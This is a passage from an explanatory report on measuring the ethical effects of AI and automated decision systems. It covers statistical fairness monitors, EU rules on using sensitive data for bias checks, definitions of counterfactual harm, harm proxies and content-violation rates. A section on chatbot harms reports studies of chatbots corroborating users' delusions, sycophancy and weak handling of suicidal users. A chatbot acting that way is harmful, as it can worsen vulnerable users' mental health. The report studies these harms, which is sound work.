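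*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,840. If the smaller group provides 200 honest claimants a week, the city has to wait 19 weeks.

| False positive rates | Honest claimants needed in each group | Weeks at 200 a week |
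|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 1 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 3 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 19 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 74 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Extra data on the larger group can shorten the wait. If that group provides ten times as many claimants as the smaller group, and the smaller group has the 12% rate, the wait falls from 19 weeks to about 11. The city could not get it below about 10 weeks however many people the larger group contained.

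The problem gets worse when an operator divides people by several characteristics at once, as it must to see whether, say, older migrant women fare worse than others. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives an extreme example from COMPAS data. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and one model had a gap in error rates of 100 percentage points. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 30 points. A minimum group size makes the figure steadier but removes the smallest groups from the check, so someone has to look at their cases individually.

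### What happens when the test runs every week

The calculation above assumes one test, run at a time fixed in advance, but a dashboard may run a test every week. If the groups have equal rates and each week's test uses new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the city would expect between two and three.

These weekly tests would also usually miss a real problem. With 200 honest claimants from each group, a test would detect the difference between 10% and 12% in only about one week in ten. It would raise an alarm in one week in twenty even if there were no difference, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a real difference.

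A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 52, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. Each test then needs more than twice as many people to have the same power. If the city instead tests all the data collected so far, successive tests overlap and the 93% figure no longer applies. Each new test still adds to the chance of a false alarm, so an operator that stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms too often. Sequential methods are designed for this kind of repeated testing.

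### Intervals that remain valid at every moment

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen beforehand. Cano and colleagues call a monitor with this guarantee pointwise sound, and note that if it runs forever, its interval will almost certainly miss the true value at least once. With a uniformly sound monitor, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, however long the monitor runs. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence.

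To use one for the gap in false positive rates, a monitor would work as follows:

1. Each time the city establishes that a claimant was honest, the monitor updates *R*, the share of honest claimants in that group whom the model has flagged.
2. It calculates a margin *ε* from the number of honest claimants so far, *t*, and the permitted chance of error, *δ*.
3. It reports the range from *R* − *ε* to *R* + *ε* for each group.
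4. It subtracts one group's range from the other's to get a range for the gap, and raises an alarm if the whole range is above the gap that the city tolerates.

For a rate that stays constant, Cano and colleagues give these margins:

one chosen moment: *ε* = √[ log(2/*δ*) / (2*t*) ]

every moment: *ε* = √[ 1.1 × (2 log(π log(*t*) / √6) + log(2/*δ*)) / *t* ]

The additional term in the second formula accounts for the unlimited number of looks. One way to obtain such a guarantee is to divide time into ever longer periods and give the *k*th period a share of 6 / (π²*k*²) of the permitted error. The first period then gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the infinitely many shares add up to 100%. The monitor can therefore run indefinitely without exceeding its permitted error of 5%.

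| Honest claimants so far | Margin at one chosen moment | Margin at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 3,840 | ±2.2 points | ±4.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

These margins are for one group. To compare two groups, the monitor has to split the permitted error between them and add their margins. With the second formula, shrinking the margin on the gap to 2 points would take about 108,000 honest claimants in each group, or more than ten years at 200 a week. The formula is cautious because it has to work for any rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Sharper formulas for low rates would shorten the wait, but almost certainly not to 19 weeks. Confidence sequences of this kind suit a large platform better than a city welfare office.

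The guarantee also depends on the rate staying constant. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone tosses one coin for a long time before switching to the other. In the long run half the tosses are heads, but before the first switch a monitor designed for a single coin would report a strong bias with high confidence.

A monitor can always calculate the gap in the outcomes it has already recorded, but it needs assumptions about how the system behaves to infer anything about the underlying rates or the future. A coin that has always landed tails may do so forever or start landing heads tomorrow, and the past tosses alone cannot show which.

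### The cumulative-sum rule

A cumulative-sum monitor looks for a recent change instead of estimating a constant rate. It keeps a running score, S, and updates it each period:

S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the gap measured in period *t*, and *k* is the gap that the operator allows. A gap above *k* raises the score *S* and a gap below *k* lowers it, but the score never falls below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit, *h*.

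Narla applied this rule to the gap in selection rates, setting *k* to 0.11 (a common research convention of 0.1, plus 0.01 of slack) and *h* to 0.1. With those settings, weekly gaps might produce the following scores.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Score | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

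The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week shows a large excess. A monitor that tested each week separately would either raise an alarm at every small excess or miss them all.

Because the score can't go below zero, a good record doesn't hide a later problem. Suppose a system has no gap for 50 weeks and then develops a 10-point gap. Five weeks later, the average gap over the whole period is less than 1 point, but a cumulative-sum monitor with *k* at 5 points would have a score of 25 points.

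Any monitor of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, so operators choose *h* according to the average time between false alarms they will accept. They also have to allow for chance gaps, which don't cancel out over time because a gap recorded without its sign is never negative. With 200 honest claimants a week in each group and a true false positive rate of 10% in both, chance alone produces an average weekly gap of about 2.4 points. If *k* were below that, the score of an even-handed system would climb until it set off the alarm.

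Narla demonstrated the rule on simulated changes, using 21 combinations of a model and a dataset, each with an adjustment meant to narrow the gap between groups. Narla then gradually widened the gap until it had returned 60% of the way to its original size. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of the simulated change, and never flagged the remaining seven. One of those seven reached a gap of almost 0.13, but too briefly for the score to pass the limit.

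The nine early alarms may be the most useful result, because a one-off audit would have recorded some of those models as improved. The test can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on real decisions, or how quickly real gaps develop.

### What current monitors can specify and guarantee

Commercial tools already recalculate fairness metrics on live data. Narla describes Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which checks each scheduled batch and sends an alert when a metric's confidence interval falls outside a permitted range. Because each batch is tested separately, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of batches unless the operator corrects for repeated testing. Researchers in formal software verification have built monitors with more explicit rules and, in some cases, mathematical guarantees.

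*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) treats the system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. A user can specify equal selection rates, equal approval rates among people who would repay, or a limit on the expense that a college's entry standard imposes on qualified applicants. The monitor works without being given the chain's probabilities. If some states can't be observed, however, the method assumes that the system has already settled into its long-run pattern, and someone must supply a limit on how long that takes. An operator that retrains its model every month may find that hard to justify.

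In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) focus on making the rules easier to write. In their tool, a fairness condition can fit on one line that closely resembles its mathematical definition. A rule for COMPAS that took 30 lines in their earlier work now takes 13, including the two-year limit on reoffending.

| Monitor | What a user can specify | What it guarantees | Data used |
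|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | gaps and ratios between groups' rates; expense for qualified applicants | an interval with a stated chance of error, at each moment or at all moments | models of a bank and a college |
| Baumeister and colleagues (2025) | gaps between groups' rates, with time limits on outcomes | an alert when the estimated gap passes a threshold | synthetic job and university applications; COMPAS records |
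| FairMon | the same, in a shorter form and with live charts | an alert when the estimated gap passes a threshold | COMPAS records; content moderation on Google Play |
| Narla | gap in selection rates | an alarm when the accumulated excess passes a limit | public datasets with simulated changes |

The Google Play data are the closest of these to live decisions. EU law requires large platforms to give reasons for moderation decisions, and FairMon collected the records for December 2025 from a public database. Software made more than 90% of the decisions about content in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. The pattern may reflect when German-speaking moderators work. The records don't include which decisions were wrong, so we can't tell from them whether German speakers were treated better or worse.

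The monitors are fast enough for practical use, and Henzinger and colleagues' version updates in less than a millisecond. The main obstacle is getting the data they require. Every monitor requires data on who belongs to which group. In the lending example, a monitor for approval rates among people who would repay also requires data on whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### The ethical cost of measuring

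Recording ethnicity, religion or health so as to check for bias creates a file that someone could steal or use to discriminate. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose weighing such harms explicitly. They define the value of an evaluation as

expected information gained − expected ethical harm − expected cost

where the ethical harm is a weighted sum of harms to privacy, fairness and other values. Nobody can calculate this precisely, and Gupta and colleagues offer it as a way of thinking rather than a measuring tool. It does make clear that a fairness check isn't automatically worth doing. A check that collects the ethnicity of 500 people to look for a 1-point gap would intrude on all of them and almost certainly learn nothing.

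They also warn that a total can hide who bears the harm. Sampling the same number of people from each group places a larger burden on small groups. To obtain 3,840 honest claimants from each group, a city would need records on more than three quarters of a minority with 5,000 honest claimants, but on less than 4% of a majority with 100,000. The file must therefore cover small groups most completely, and their members often have the most reason to fear its misuse.

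Guessing group membership from names doesn't avoid the problem, because the guess is arguably sensitive information itself and a person can't easily correct it. Gosciak and colleagues add that official racial categories may not match how people see themselves, and that careless use can entrench those categories. They still favour recording race to measure disparities that might otherwise go unnoticed, but stress that this doesn't justify using race in decisions about individual patients.

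### What EU law permits

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so comparing men with women is legally simpler than comparing ethnic groups. In 2026 the EU widened an exception for bias checks through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending its AI Act. The EU published the law as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

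Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new Article 4a. The article allows providers, which develop AI systems, to exceptionally use special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. Its second paragraph extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For this second group, the permission covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

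Six conditions apply in both situations:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It doesn't transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
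- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission's original proposal allowed such processing for all AI systems, with appropriate safeguards. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised allowing it only where strictly necessary and within clear limits. The final text requires strict necessity in both situations. Its paragraph on deployers and other systems permits organisations to check for bias but creates no obligation to do so.

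The first condition makes the methods for incomplete data legally relevant. If an operator can answer its question with a range calculated from census data, it will struggle to show that it needs each person's ethnicity. A range 57 points wide would help it make that case. The ban on access by other parties makes outside audits harder, although an auditor could write the tests and let the operator run them, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam.

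The deletion rule fits a single correction better than continuous monitoring. An operator that has corrected a bias must delete the data, but it can't check whether the bias has returned without collecting group membership for new cases. It could keep weekly totals for each group instead of individual records, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from the totals. Those totals would be enough to run a cumulative-sum monitor, but not to divide the same people into smaller groups later.

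## Harm: what can be counted and what cannot be observed

A fairness monitor compares how often a system makes mistakes about different groups, but it doesn't measure how those mistakes affected people. Even when an honest claimant loses her payments after a council's model flags her, nobody can observe whether the model harmed her, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

### Worse off than otherwise

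The most widely discussed definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. If a model stopped a claimant's payments but a caseworker would have stopped them anyway, the model left her no worse off, so on this account it didn't harm her.

That verdict is hard to accept in some cases. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before another thief, Eve, would have taken them. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so the account implies that Alice didn't harm him. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. An operator could use the same reasoning to dismiss every false accusation by its model that its careless staff would also have made.

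The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. In an example from *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Batman doesn't give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. The case is less clear when a chatbot answers a claimant's question correctly but doesn't mention another benefit she could get. If the council has a duty to tell her, the omission looks like a harm.

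Judging harm also requires choosing a baseline, the alternative with which to compare what happened. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers allow drivers 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a safety fence, which injures him. Bob would have suffered worse injuries if the car had done nothing, but he says he could have avoided any injury if it had alerted him. He and the manufacturer can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about which baseline to use.

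Philosophers continue to repair the account. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version meant to solve the preemption problem, and *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes prioritizing the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. Others would rather drop the concept of harm altogether.

### Two formal definitions

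Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, such as giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. Let *U* be a person's well-being after the action taken, and *U*\* what it would have been after the default action. Then

expected harm = average of max(0, *U*\* − *U*)

In calculating expected harm, people whom the action helped count as zero, so their gains don't cancel anyone else's losses. Expected benefit is the average of max(0, *U* − *U*\*), and benefit minus harm equals the ordinary average effect. A decision-maker can subtract a further λ times the harm from this effect, where λ expresses how averse to harm they are. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

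Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person under two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level, *d*.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) sets the amount of harm at

max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*)

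where *u* is the person's actual well-being and *u*′ is their well-being in the better outcome. Suppose a waiter can expect a 20% tip on a $100 bill. If the customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the harm is worth $4, because $5 was the most she could give. If she has $30 and leaves $20, she could have been more generous but has harmed nobody.

The two definitions handle Alice's theft in similar ways. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve did nothing and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice caused the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by leaving out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeler choose which effects to leave out.

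The definitions differ more over an example from Richens and colleagues. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 16% | 20% |

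Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have survived untreated, while Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and take a cure as the default. If the treatments' effects are independent, four fifths of the 20% who die after Treatment 1 would have survived with Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues count everyone whom Treatment 2 kills as harmed, because it kills them before the disease can.

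Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that under the rival definition, harmless actions sometimes count as harmful, and that applying it takes too much computation for all but simple models. For monitoring, a default action is easier to apply, since an operator can usually name the procedure that its system replaced. But if the old procedure was bad, the comparison makes the new system look better than it is. A default level based on what people are owed fits the idea of an ethical metric better, although someone has to defend the level chosen.

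Counting the people harmed can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three options for tuberculosis, where outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | rank 1 for one sixth of patients, rank 4 for five sixths | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | rank 2 for half, rank 5 for half | 3.5 |
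| Weak antibiotics | rank 3 for five sixths, rank 6 for one sixth | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An operator that kept replacing its chatbot with a version that helped at least as many users as it harmed could therefore end up with one that harms more users than it helps, compared with the original. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average well-being, which can't produce such a cycle. But if only survival counts, the average can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2 either. Measuring every version against one fixed baseline avoids the cycle and still distinguishes the two treatments.

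### What a randomised comparison leaves open

Suppose the council randomly assigns half its claims to caseworkers who use the model and half to caseworkers alone. A year later, 10% of claimants in the first group are behind with the rent, compared with 12% in the second, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance. The model has reduced arrears on average, but it may still have harmed many people. Both of these columns, given per 1,000 claimants, fit the results.

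| What would happen to the claimant | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the rent under either process | 880 | 780 |
| Falls behind under either process | 100 | 0 |
| Falls behind only with the model (harmed) | 0 | 100 |
| Falls behind only without the model (helped) | 20 | 120 |

Each claimant goes through only one process, so the council can't tell which column is closer to the truth. In general, if *p*₁ is the rate of bad outcomes with the system and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

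max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

Here the limits on the share of claimants harmed are max(0, 0.10 − 0.12) = 0 and min(0.10, 0.88) = 0.10, or 10%. The council didn't need an experiment to find the upper limit, since the model can't have harmed more people than had a bad outcome with it. The experiment shows only that the share of claimants helped is 2 percentage points larger than the share harmed.

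Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that more data of the same kind can't narrow this range, although information about individuals can. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claimants had rent arrears before they applied. Of these, 90 would fall behind without the model and 60 with it. Of the other 900, 30 would fall behind without the model and 40 with it. The model then harmed between 0 and 10 people in the first group and between 10 and 40 in the second. The overall range narrows from 0–10% to 1–5%, so the model must have harmed at least 1% of claimants, which couldn't be determined from the overall figures alone.

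Researchers can narrow the range further with assumptions about how a person's two possible outcomes are related:

- If the system harms nobody, the share is 0%. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) calls this monotonicity, and also describes a weaker assumption that limits harm to a small amount.
- If the two outcomes are independent, the share is 0.88 × 0.10 = 8.8%. Assuming independence separately within the two rent groups gives 4.5%.
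- If people who do badly under one process tend to do badly under the other, the share is at most 8.8%.

Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, reject such assumptions as untestable and divide people into groups instead. Monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment harms no one, is especially unhelpful for an operator that wants to know whether its system harms anyone.

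Some statisticians think the average effect is all a decision-maker needs, which is reasonable if helping one person makes up for harming another to the same degree. But if the council gives harm one and a half times the weight of benefit, it should keep the model under the left-hand column (20 helped, none harmed) and drop it under the right-hand one (120 helped and 100 harmed, for a weighted harm of 150). The council could not learn which column is correct even from a perfect experiment.

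### The counts that stand in for harm

Operators therefore count events that they can record.

| Count | What it records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous outputs | answers that a reader or classifier judges dangerous | users may ignore the answers, or act on harmful ones that looked safe |
| Complaints | people who noticed a problem and objected | some people don't know what happened or fear the consequences of complaining |
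| Appeals upheld | decisions that a reviewer reversed | who appeals, and how strict the reviewers are |
| Incident reports | events that someone thought worth recording | small, repeated harms may never seem worth a report |

Even a careful count of hazardous outputs can be a poor measure of harm. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians judged four chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. Researchers had written the questions to resemble those of patients, so the study shows how often the models gave dangerous advice in a test, but not how many patients followed such advice or what they would have found with a search engine.

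The number of complaints depends on how willing people are to complain as well as on how many have something to complain about. Suppose the council wrongly stops payments to 200 people in one year, and 10% of them complain. The next year it wrongly stops payments to 150, but it has translated its letters and added an online form, and 40% complain. Complaints rise from 20 to 60 although the number of mistakes has fallen by a quarter. The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If claimants who speak little English are half as likely as others to complain about a mistake, then equal numbers of complaints per claimant would mean that mistakes are twice as common among them.

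The council can estimate the number of unreported cases if it has a second source. Suppose a charity's helpline recorded 50 of the people affected in the second year, and 20 of them had also complained to the council. If the two sources are independent, the council's 60 complaints cover 20/50, or 40%, of all cases, so the estimated total is 60 / 0.4 = 150. But people who complain to one body are probably more likely to contact the other, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Interviewing a random sample of claimants would avoid this problem but would cost more.

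### Weighing minor harms against severe ones

A simple count gives an hour of wasted time the same weight as an eviction. Many people would prefer an index that weights each harm by its severity and adds up the results. Suppose the council tests two versions of its benefits chatbot on equal numbers of users and manages to trace these harms to each version.

| | Minor (wasted time) | Moderate (missed payment) | Severe (eviction) | Index with weights 1, 5, 20 | Index with weights 1, 10, 100 |
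|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100 | 10 | 1 | 170 | 300 |
| Version B | 40 | 12 | 3 | 160 | 460 |

Version B looks slightly safer with the first set of weights and much more dangerous with the second. If a minor harm has a weight of 1, Version A has the higher index whenever the other two weights add up to less than 30. The records can't show whether an eviction is 20 or 100 times as bad as a wasted hour.

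Large weights also make an index unstable. With a weight of 100, the ranking depends mainly on four evictions. If both versions caused evictions at the same underlying rate, four cases would still split 3–1 or 4–0 more than 60% of the time.

If harms are added together and a headache has any positive weight, enough headaches will outweigh a death, which many people refuse to accept. A total also doesn't reflect who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The victims are effectively random under one policy and all from the same poor minority under the other. Because the totals are equal, they propose adding a penalty, α, whenever the average harm in a protected group exceeds the population's average by more than β, though someone still has to choose α, β and the list of groups. If the minority has 5,000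 members, its average harm is 0.2, compared with 0.01 overall, so a β of 0.1 would trigger the penalty.

### Evidence of harm to chatbot users

Research on chatbots and mental health runs into most of these difficulties. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users expressed suicidal thoughts to it each week. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have been better off for the conversation, so the figure isn't a count of people harmed.

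Some researchers test chatbots without involving users. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) gave 17 chatbots the same scripted conversations, in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts and turns down a suggestion to seek help. The study recorded, among other things, whether each chatbot repeated the suggestion. This kind of test makes it easy to compare chatbots, but it measures the potential for harm rather than harm to actual users.

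*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) defends this choice for live monitoring on the grounds that an operator can observe a running model's behaviour but not the harm to users. It recommends measures that need few enough resources to apply at scale and that can be added up over a conversation. Adding them up matters because, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues, users may lose sleep, withdraw from other people or drift towards delusions over days or weeks without any single answer being overtly unsafe. A monitor that scores answers one at a time could miss this.

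Other studies start with people who may have been harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 real-world reports. Its survey also accepted second-hand accounts from parents, siblings and partners, and asked whether the user had come to see the AI as conscious or had withdrawn from relationships. Such reports can show what kinds of harm to look for but not how common those harms are, because people with nothing to report had no reason to respond.

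Even a detailed account of one patient may not establish what caused the harm. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case in which clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several interacting factors that contributed to the patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause. Nobody can know how ill the patient would have become without the chatbot.

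*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. The users answered questions about their sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life at the start and after four weeks. The study also measured grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself, as a possible harm, which earlier evaluations had rarely done. But everyone in the study used Ash, so there was no comparison group. People often seek support when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better a month later without Ash.

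A randomised trial can deal with that problem, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* cites one by Fang and colleagues on extended chatbot use. Rare harms are still difficult to detect. By the formula used earlier for gaps between groups, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in a severe harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000. It would also measure only the net change, not how many people the chatbot harmed and how many it protected.

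The lack of reliable rates is therefore unsurprising. SmarterArticles also reports on an August 2026 review of the mental health harms of chatbots, which started with 3,137 papers and kept 119. The reviewers identified 22 types of harm but concluded that how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) occur, and how they affect users, remains unclear.

### Harms with no single victim

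Some harms have no identifiable victim who could complain. Suppose translation software reduces the number of trainee posts in a city from 200 to 100, and 1,000 people apply. A hundred people have lost a post they would otherwise have had, but no applicant can show that she is one of them. She can show only that her chance of getting a post fell from 20% to 10%. The effect on the profession may appear only years later, when there are too few experienced translators to check the software's work.

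Effects on public debate are harder to measure because they spread to people who don't use the system. Kallus's limits assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. If researchers gave a chatbot to a random half of voters and it filled public forums with plausible nonsense, the other half would read the nonsense too. Both halves would be worse off, so a comparison might show no difference. Researchers could compare whole towns instead, but they would need many towns, and people in different towns debate each other online. An operator can track signs such as the share of posts written by software or the level of trust in news, but a change in either could have many causes.

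Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, try to score a system's effects on human life more broadly. They start from the "capabilities approach" of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which assesses well-being by what people are able to do and be, including bodily health and the freedom to associate with others. An assessor selects the capabilities relevant to the system's purpose, chooses measures for each, which can be qualitative, and puts them on a Human Impact Scorecard. In one of their examples, a hospital is choosing between two programs that detect diabetic eye disease, one of which may miss more cases while the other may cause more unnecessary treatment.

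The scorecard has an advantage over a severity index because it can show losses and gains side by side without first converting them into one unit. The hospital needs weights only if each program does better on some lines, and even then it can see what it would give up with each choice. But selecting capabilities by the system's purpose makes diffuse harms easy to leave out. The hospital would include patients' eyesight, but perhaps not whether future doctors will still learn to read a retinal scan. Jenkins and Nericcio leave a broader analysis of social effects, and other kinds of harm, to future work.

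## Norm-conformance: measuring how often a system breaks a rule

Norm-conformance is the extent to which a system's behaviour follows a stated rule, policy or standard. Operators can measure it even when they can't observe whom the system harms, because they can compare logged outputs with the written rule without working out what would have happened otherwise. Social media companies have measured it for years, and AI developers have begun to publish similar figures. These figures can mislead, because breaches are often so rare that graders' mistakes outnumber them, and because a system can follow every rule and still treat people badly.

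### What it takes to detect a breach

MagicSchool makes lesson planners, chatbots and writing tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated graders that check the output of these products. Each grader is a language model with a rubric, a set of written instructions for spotting one type of failure. The rubrics differ a good deal in what detecting a failure requires.

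A program can check some rules exactly from the logs. For example, the log can record that an answer stopped mid-sentence because it reached a length limit, and a file with a missing bracket won't open. MagicSchool uses a language model to look for truncated and malformed answers as well, but a simple program could catch many of them.

Other rules have a fairly settled meaning, but applying them takes a trained person or classifier. One MagicSchool grader checks for harmful content and mishandled crises, and any list of forbidden words would miss some bad replies to a pupil who mentions self-harm. Someone also has to look at a picture to decide whether it breaks Facebook's rules on nudity.

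Open standards have to be interpreted each time they are applied. Another MagicSchool grader checks for excessive, unearned praise, and good teachers will differ over how much praise a struggling nine-year-old has earned. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, contains many such standards. In the preface, Anthropic accepts that the models might not always meet them and promises to be open about where they fall short.

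### Estimating a violation rate

The violation rate is the share of outputs or decisions that break a stated rule. A count alone is much less informative. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without a baseline, a later rise could mean that more users were dangerous, that the service had grown, or that staff had become quicker to refer users to the police.

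Social media companies usually divide by views instead of posts, and call the result prevalence. If post *j* has *C*ⱼ views, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 when the post breaks the policy and 0 when it doesn't, then

prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks the rules. If every post has 100 views, prevalence is 0.1%. If the offending post has 10,000 views and the others still have 100 each, prevalence rises to 9.1%.

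YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and combines their decisions into an estimate that excludes spam. The first figure YouTube (2021) published was 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned, Barnett (2021) called the statistical method "thoroughly sensible".

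Meta's *Prevalence* describes much the same procedure for Facebook and Instagram. People label the sampled content against the written policy, sometimes in pairs, with a third person to break ties. Meta samples more heavily where violations of a policy are more likely. The measure covers the parts of the two services that account for over 90% of views, but leaves out private messages. The table shows some recent changes and the reasons given in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

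| Content | Earlier prevalence | Later prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity on Instagram, to late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | changes in reviewers' training and workflow |
| Nudity on Facebook, to mid-2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent content on Facebook, to mid-2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | events in the world |

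The Instagram figures rose because reviewers changed how they labelled the sampled content. The two ranges are 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap, so a reader would naturally conclude that users were seeing more nudity, but the intervals account only for sampling error.

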